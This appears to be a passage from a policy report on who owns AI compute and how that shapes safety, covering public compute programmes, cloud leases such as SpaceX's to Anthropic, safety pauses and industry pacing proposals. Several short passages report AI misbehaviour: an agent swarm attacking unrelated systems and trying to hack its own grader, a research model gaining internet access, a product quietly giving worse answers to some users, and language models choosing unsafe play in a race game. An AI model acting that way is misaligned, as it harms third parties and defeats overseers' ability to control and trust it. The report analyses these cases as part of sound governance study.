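The most direct remedy is public compute, meaning chips that governments or universities own or pay for and let researchers or the public use. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on government-funded supercomputers. In April 2026 it had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030.

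The European Union has 19 "AI Factories", which combine computing sites with support for users, and wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), industry-led groups will build and run the new sites, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. The second phase of each site must have at least four times as many chips as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*.

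OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 give a sense of scale:

| Public programme | Chips | Compared with OpenAI in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource, April 2026 | About 6,500 | 0.4% |
| The same, twenty times larger | Equivalent to about 130,000 | 7% |
| One EU AI Factory | Up to 25,000 | 1.4% |
| Seven EU gigafactories, second phase | At least 700,000 | 40% |

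The size of an AI Factory comes from CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025), and the last row assumes that the most powerful one has 25,000 chips. The table counts every chip as one H100, which overstates the power of the Intel chips in Cambridge and understates that of the newer chips the gigafactories would buy. The gigafactories could therefore match OpenAI's 2025 fleet, but they will open no earlier than 2028, when OpenAI will probably have far more.

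The EU's AI gigafactories may also never reach that size. The headline figure is €30 billion, but private investors are supposed to provide at least €20 billion of it. Only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened in July 2026, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026).

The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), is harder to measure in chips. It began in 2024 as a pilot that connected researchers with computing power, data and models from public agencies and companies. According to the NSF, the US science funding agency, it has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private partners. GovExec (2026) reports that the partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

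In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent NAIRR operations centre. The money is for running the programme and cannot be used to buy hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A government task force had earlier proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $2.6 billion on compute and infrastructure in less than a month.

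Public programmes cannot compete with the leading companies at this scale, but they can help researchers study how models fail. A team with a twentieth of the Bristol machine would have 272 chips, 68 times as many as the typical academic in the 2024 survey. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest reserving public compute for work that companies are likely to neglect, such as research on safety and on how large models work. Without such a rule, most of it may go to institutions that already do well. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023.

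Studying a company's best model also requires access to the model. Developers can provide this through structured access, which lets approved researchers examine a model under controlled conditions without receiving a copy. This protects the company's secrets and limits misuse, but the company usually decides who may investigate it. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that NAIRR could set common rules for access.

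One objection is that spreading computing power more widely makes dangerous AI easier to build. Public machines are currently too small for this to be a serious worry at the frontier. All 6,500 British chips working on one model for 100 days could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, just over 1% of the 10²⁷ that some proposals treat as a danger threshold. But if algorithms improve at the estimated rates, one to four years from now the same chips could train a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today.

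The operator of a public machine can also refuse or stop a project, so spreading access to compute does not have to mean giving up control of it. The British government, for example, will keep control over who may use its planned £750 million supercomputer, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026).

### Open models and a research commons

Konwinski proposes a "research commons", much bigger than today's public programmes, where leading scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and state-of-the-art models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He accepts that it would have less money than the largest AI companies, but thinks scarcity could push researchers towards ideas that those companies overlook.

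Konwinski's main concern is who makes the decisions. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which a product could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. He regards many leaders of AI companies as thoughtful, but writes that "good intentions are not a governance system".

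The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue for public AI, meaning models that public bodies develop and run for everyone's benefit. People could choose a model whose developers answer to voters instead of shareholders. Public AI would give the public more than research access, but it would also give a government control of a powerful model. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to misuse one.

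Releasing open-weight models is a cheaper way to share the results of expensive training, because the developer pays for the training once and others can build on the model. Outsiders can also do good work with much less computing power. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, performs comparably on several benchmarks.

Open weights do not remove the advantage of owning compute. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that the best closed models may stay ahead, and that making money from an open model may still take a lot of capital. A company that releases its models' weights can also stop doing so at any time.

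The misuse objection is much stronger here than it is for public compute. Konwinski agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he doesn't favour openness at all costs. But he argues that safety comes from correcting errors. Medicine and aviation became safer, he says, because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so more researchers should be able to study the most dangerous AI.

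This is a good argument for letting more researchers examine powerful models, but a weaker one for letting everyone download them. When investigators find a fault in an aircraft, regulators can ground the fleet until engineers fix it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Konwinski's commons could avoid this problem by keeping its most dangerous models on its own machines. It would then need a fairer way to decide who gets access than the companies have now.

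### Competition policy

AI Now doubts that handing out computing time will change much by itself. It notes that the original NAIRR proposal would have amounted to one or a few contracts with the big cloud companies, so public money would have gone to the firms whose power it was meant to offset. The EU's plan has a similar weakness, since most of the chips will be American.

Regulators can use competition policy to change the market itself. A non-discrimination rule could require a cloud company to offer other AI developers the same terms as its own developers. This would matter to companies such as Anthropic that compete with the cloud companies they rent from. Interoperability rules could help customers move their data and software to another provider. Regulators could also block mergers. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway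 industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

These measures could help smaller companies more than universities. Competition can reduce a cloud company's profit on each chip, but it can't make a $2 billion training run cheap. Even American computing departments at the 90th percentile of funding spent only $45.5 million each on research, according to the latest survey that Allen and Taufer cite. Marciniak therefore considers competition policy necessary but insufficient, and would combine it with public research capacity.

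Stronger competition might also increase racing. AI Now argues instead that concentration encourages cloud companies to release products before they are ready, to protect their position. Both could be true, since a dominant company may rush to keep its lead, and a new rival may make it rush even more. AI Now's argument is mostly about products released too early, which is a different danger from developers losing control of a much more capable system.

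Whether wider access adds to the race depends on how people use it. A group of companies that uses a gigafactory to catch up with OpenAI is competing to build the first superhuman AI, unlike a university team that tests models for hidden faults. In the economic models, a cautious public project or full publication of research can reduce the danger, but governments mostly promote their programmes as ways to compete. The NSF presents NAIRR as a contribution to American leadership, and the EU wants its gigafactories to strengthen "technological leadership" and "strategic autonomy". It may be hard to put caution first in programmes with those aims.

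### Bargaining over data

Vincent and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone else to own chips. AI companies need information from journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users, but each person's contribution is worth too little to give them any bargaining power. Information is also cheap to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Companies with enough compute to process huge amounts of information can then keep most of the value.

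Under collective bargaining, people who produce information would join organisations that negotiate for them, much as trade unions do over wages. A group of news publishers, for example, could refuse to let AI companies train on new articles until the companies agreed to terms. These could include payment, limits on how the companies use the resulting models, and regular reports on what they do with the data. In principle, this could give outsiders some influence over safety as well as a share of the profits.

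Several things would have to change first. Competition law often forbids sellers from setting terms together, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that these groups are legal. They also call for better ways to measure how much a dataset improves a model. The groups would also need to stop companies from getting the same data through unauthorised copies, which is difficult once the data is online.

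Bargaining would work best for new information that companies cannot easily replace, and would do little about data they have already collected. If every developer had to pay the same price, bargaining could strengthen the largest companies, just as expensive audits could. The groups could avoid this by charging small developers and researchers less.

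## Does owning the hardware give control over the AI that runs on it?

Changing who owns AI chips will change what happens with AI only if the owners have some control over the models that run on them. All four views assume to some degree that owners have this control. It is easy to see when one company owns the chips and builds the models, as Google does. But OpenAI and Anthropic build their models mostly on other companies' hardware.

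Owning the hardware gives the owner the power to refuse or withdraw a tenant's computing capacity, set the price, and decide which customers come first. An owner could also gain access to the tenant's models, for example through a licence to run them, or influence who runs the tenant and what they may decide. It normally has to bargain for these last two powers, often by investing in the tenant.

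### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In February 2026, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil". Three months later, SpaceX leased Anthropic all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre where xAI had trained its model Grok. The lease covered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*.

Both companies needed the deal. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage were growing 80-fold a year. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, had more chips than Grok's users needed. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had also struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX was about to go public and wanted a big customer. Musk was also suing OpenAI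 at the time, and the lease helped OpenAI's main competitor.

SpaceX disclosed in its share-offering filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total as nearly $45 billion. Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice. The two descriptions are compatible if the 180 days include the notice period, though The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* treats them as contradictory. SpaceX's final prospectus ruled out notice in the first three months, so neither party could leave before about six months, and Anthropic could count on the computing power for only that long.

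The lease did not lapse after those six months. The companies had already enlarged it, and by late September its ceiling was $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters. In October, Anthropic's own share-offering filing gave a higher figure still. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two companies' filings:

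| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End date if nobody cancels | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 (two agreements) |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

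On 20 November, *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) still described agreements running to 2029. Musk has since claimed that Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts, more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1 (Seyfferth, *Musk*, 2026). The lease is therefore still in force in December 2026 and much larger than it was in May. Neither company can give notice until January.

### Taking the capacity back

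When SpaceX announced the lease, Musk wrote on X that the company could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". It is unclear whether the contracts include this condition. The formal announcement left it out (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*), and SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to file the contracts. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

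Even if the clause exists, it may add little in the long run, because from 2027 SpaceX will be able to end the agreements with three months' notice and without giving a reason. The clause would matter most in an emergency, such as a model attacking hospitals, when three months would be too long to wait. SpaceX could presumably cut the power the same day, but without the clause it might have to defend that decision in court.

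Musk has also given a more ordinary reason for taking the chips back: SpaceX might need them if computing power becomes very scarce. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" in that case. One investor whom Roytburg interviewed gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and saw the main risk as Musk changing his mind.

Withdrawing the capacity could cost SpaceX a lot of revenue. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided about $5 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, in the third quarter of 2026. By late November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Google pays about $920 million a month (Begeek, 2026, *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic*), and the developer Reflection AI pays $150 million (Constantin, 2026,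 *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). At the full October price, Anthropic would pay about three-quarters of the three companies' combined rent.

SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could "easily" redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers because frontier AI compute was scarce. If that is right, the threat to withdraw the capacity is credible. But SpaceX was explaining why its business did not depend substantially on Anthropic, so it had a reason to make the capacity sound easy to rent to someone else. The rent has also more than doubled since then, to $3.1 billion a month, which few companies could pay.

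Anthropic would have trouble replacing SpaceX's chips quickly. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of what it spent on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the $5 billion matches what SpaceX's largest customer paid, although neither filing connects the two. Anthropic has arranged a great deal of future capacity, but $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or can still be cancelled, and it expects to pay nearly all of that after September 2027. Anthropic could lose SpaceX's chips by the end of May. It would then probably have to limit what customers could use, or do less research, but it could keep operating on chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

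SpaceX has not withdrawn anything so far, but in September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli military. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. It also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. An owner can stop a customer from using its machines for something it objects to, but the customer may be able to continue on another company's machines.

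### Price and priority

The hardware's owner can also raise the rent by threatening to end the lease. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that SpaceX could cancel the lease when data centres were scarce and offer it again at two or three times the price, leaving Anthropic little choice but to accept. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

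Doubling the October price would cost Anthropic another $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A smaller increase might be enough to make cancelling worthwhile for SpaceX. If the chips earned nothing for two months and SpaceX then rented them out for 20% more, it would recover the lost rent within a year. SpaceX's power depends on the market, however. In a glut, Anthropic could threaten to cancel unless it got a discount.

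A tenant can protect itself with a longer contract, which is also cheaper. Anthropic's short-term compute "costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. But longer contracts also bind the tenant. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It owes much of this no matter how little compute it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

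These bills could affect safety even if no landlord tries to influence it, because they make slowing down more expensive. If Anthropic paused the release of a model for six months, it would lose sales but still owe a large part of the rent. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A company that had borrowed to build its own data centres would face similar pressure from its lenders.

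Anthropic also warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list many risks that never happen in these filings, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has put its own needs ahead of Anthropic's.

There is better evidence that owners set priorities inside their own companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind gets slightly less than half of Google's AI compute, even including what the cloud division uses to run Gemini models for businesses. Google could give DeepMind more by renting less to outsiders, including Anthropic, but it serves both and rents extra capacity from SpaceX.

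Meta's priorities have changed faster. Its recommender systems still used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025. Later that year, however, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the company's new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Meta signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Moving a tenth of them from advertising to the lab would give it 230,000, about three-quarters of Colossus 1's capacity, and Meta could do this without negotiating with another company.

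SpaceX has sidelined some of its own AI projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine, while renting chips to competitors. Udinmwen reports that Musk warned renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI. An owner that mainly wants money may therefore help a rival's models advance faster than its own. If a company falls behind in the race between developers, its rivals can still use its chips to compete.

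### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's need for compute helped change its legal form before any cloud company had much power over it. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could offer investors a limited return, saying it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and skilled staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI also made the change to compete with the salaries and shares that technology companies offered researchers, and a charity could hardly have raised the money needed for compute or staff.

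Exclusivity meant that OpenAI's growth depended on how much capacity Microsoft was willing to provide. It loosened this dependence in stages:

- In January 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which let it match other suppliers' offers. OpenAI announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with Oracle and the investor SoftBank, on the same day.
- In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal. It received a stake of about 27% and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.
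- In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon, and it expanded that relationship in February 2026. It had also signed with Google in 2025.

By May 2026, Amazon was also selling access to OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft had therefore lost the power to decide how much compute OpenAI could have, six or seven years after gaining it, though it was well paid for giving it up. OpenAI had a product that other cloud companies wanted to host, and a smaller developer might not have been able to negotiate the same freedom.

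### Access to models and influence over governance

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. The FTC had ordered the companies to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies held significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the cloud companies' investment on their partners' cloud services. Some terms gave the cloud companies exclusivity, a right to be consulted or a degree of control over certain decisions.

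The cloud companies could also obtain technical and business information that others lacked, and in some cases could use the developer's models and other intellectual property. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for rivals to obtain computing power and engineers. The report is good evidence of what the contracts allowed, but it contains much less information about how often the cloud companies used these rights. It also predates OpenAI's new terms and the SpaceX lease.

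Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells the results to its customers. Epoch AI estimates that this computing power could add about 25% to OpenAI's total, but OpenAI doesn't have operational control over it. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. If OpenAI moved all its own work to other suppliers, Microsoft could still run the models covered by the agreement. This gives Microsoft a kind of control that a company only renting hardware to OpenAI would lack.

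The terms that SpaceX and Anthropic have disclosed do not give SpaceX a licence to Claude, Anthropic's model. But Claude's parameters must be on the machines Anthropic rents from SpaceX while the model runs there, so Anthropic relies on security and the law to stop SpaceX from copying them.

Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's governance was clearest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not overrule it. But it offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Microsoft's chips made the offer more attractive because researchers could have continued their work there, but the offer would have given Microsoft little influence if the staff had supported the board. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer seat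 on the board and gave it up in July 2024.

Anthropic has tried to limit this kind of influence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in it, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. A cloud company that wanted to change Anthropic's policy would have to use its power as a supplier or lender instead.

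Anthropic is trying to reduce that power too. It runs its models on four kinds of chips and has software that moves work between them. It also plans its own data centres, where it will lease the chips for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion. But Forlini reports that Google and Amazon may provide $35 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure this year, so some of the same companies could still have power over it.

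### Which powers owners have used

| Power | Used in practice | Only on paper so far | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or withdraw capacity | Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit | SpaceX's right to give notice; Musk's condition about harm, if it is in the contract | Lost rent, notice periods, other suppliers |
| Set price and priority | Higher prices for short-term compute; allocation inside Google, Meta and SpaceX | Cancelling Anthropic's lease to raise the rent | Long contracts, a glut of chips |
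| Obtain access to models | Microsoft runs and sells OpenAI's models | Some of the rights that FTC staff found | Licence terms and end dates |
| Influence governance | Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 | Consultation and control rights that FTC staff found | Non-voting shares, independent boards, staff loyalty |

A company that rents out hardware can make an AI developer's work slower or more expensive, but none of these cases shows one choosing what a developer's model learns or whose instructions it follows. To do that, the hardware owner would need access to the model or control of the company developing it. Google, Meta and SpaceX have both over their own AI. If one of them wanted to use AI to seize power, it would not need a licence from anyone else, whereas a company that only rents out hardware would first have to obtain a capable model.

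Companies that own the hardware can stop an AI system more easily than they can steer it, but no single owner could shut down OpenAI or Anthropic, because both developers use several suppliers. The largest of these suppliers are all American, so the US government could cut off a developer if it had the legal power to direct them.

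## Do the companies' incentives reduce safety in practice?

Companies that rent out chips have little control over what their customers train, so developers mostly decide how to balance speed and safety. The theory of racing predicts that competition will push them towards speed. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how the same companies would behave without rivals. Some evidence comes from how they use their compute, what they have given up for safety, and what they ask of one another.

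### Safety's share of compute

About half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025, but that figure does not separate research on stronger models from research on safer ones. No frontier developer seems to have published the share of its compute that went to safety in 2025 or 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. He gives no number, and "efforts" could mean staff, money or chips, so nobody can check the claim. The 5% safety share in Gan's model is also an assumption that public data can neither confirm nor refute.

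In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told *Fortune* that month that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

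The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount of compute and OpenAI's fleet was growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 21,000, or 1.2% of what OpenAI was using two years later. "Secured" may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. Keeping the promise would have been much easier by 2025 than in 2023, but the team did not last that long.

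This is the clearest known case of a developer withholding compute from safety research. Competition may not have been the only reason. OpenAI also needed chips to serve ChatGPT's users, and Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, which probably hurt the team's standing with Altman.

Even an honest company would struggle to calculate the share of its compute that goes to safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the company could count that compute as safety work or as product development. Without a common definition, developers could raise their published shares by relabelling work they already do.

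### Pauses and delays

In the second half of 2026, several companies gave up some time or capability for safety. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

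That pause lasted 11 days and followed a security failure. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same, since a worse failure could have led to lawsuits or a government ban.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way. The company put off pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it.

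In Gan's main calibration, a racing lab would accept a six-week delay only if the delay cut the hazard by about 11%. Anthropic may expect six weeks of work to cut it that much, or it may feel less pressure than the labs in the model. The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems, because demand for its models had outgrown its chips earlier in the year, and chips not pretraining a new model can serve customers. The only public account of the delay comes from Anthropic's chief executive, and outsiders don't know the original schedule.

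Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making future models more capable. If it trained such a model every three months, its capability researchers would be without the newest one about 15% of the time. This is a small restriction, but it applies to using AI to speed up AI research, which many people consider the most dangerous use.

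The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability instead of time. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched in October. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made. It probably didn't lose many sales, since few customers want a chatbot mainly for hacking, although people who defend computer systems use much of the same knowledge.

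These cases show that companies make some sacrifices for safety despite competition. But the pauses and delays lasted weeks, while in Gan's model, labs under a common rule would take more than four years longer than racing labs to get through the takeoff period.

### Proposals to slow down together

Many people inside the companies say their employers face the pressure the economists describe. In July, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The petition said that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone, The Decoder reports. These employees are in a good position to know, but blaming rivals is also convenient for a company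 that does not want to slow down.

Their employers have asked for something similar. In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In September, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

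Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was the most detailed of these calls. He gave two reasons for its timing. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

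He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

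Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and the White House Accord later called for similar steps across the industry. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

A self-interested company could have made the same proposal. Amodei says that coordinated pacing could provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". It might even be profitable, because a developer that spends half its compute on research could rent some of that compute to customers instead, without worrying that rivals would overtake it in the meantime. Evaluators cost much less than a delay and help a company's reputation. Limits on speed could also make it harder for newcomers to catch up.

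The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found more evidence of competitive pressure in Anthropic's share-offering filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he concludes that the company will accept evaluators but won't otherwise limit its pace unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. The six-week delay, which Anthropic revealed a month later, suggests it will do a little more on its own than he expected.

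In an essay published on 22 November, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after pretraining, so a lower score is better. Labs would agree on a series of limits and would not cross one until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also called for agreed limits. The Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no one outside the companies to check the results. OpenAI's own scores come from a test on its private code, so other labs cannot reproduce them.

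OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But a self-interested company could still expect to gain from the limits. The limits would hold back its rivals, it would assess its own work, and it could keep improving its products through later training, which perplexity does not measure.

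*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how fast AI would progress under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not at all sure of, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more work into everything else.

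Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In his figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly identical pretraining scores but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference came from later training.

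Kaplan also brought up outside evaluators. Anthropic already works with some, so a rule requiring them would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. But his objection to perplexity is good whatever his motives, and Ivanov's estimate supports it. By early December the companies had published three essays and two sets of scores but had not agreed on a limit.

### People and language models in a race game

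In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models play a game about an AI race. The human results came from an earlier experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players each run a company and choose Safe or Unsafe development every round, without seeing the other's choice for that round. Safe moves the company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earns 1 point in a round if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

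The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end wins 100 points, or the players split them if they are tied. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who finishes behind never suffers a setback.

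These are the average totals for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the lowest risk level, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so players gain nothing by agreeing to be careful. At the highest risk level, constant recklessness does very badly, but a little recklessness can still raise a player's score. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes that choice scores 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie.

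People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The averages for the seven language models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People also played in much more varied ways than the models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among the human players, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fit one of two patterns. A person's next move depended mostly on what the rival had just done, and people who were behind took more risks. In races between three to five language models, adding players did not steadily increase Unsafe play, although the simplest racing theory predicts that it would.

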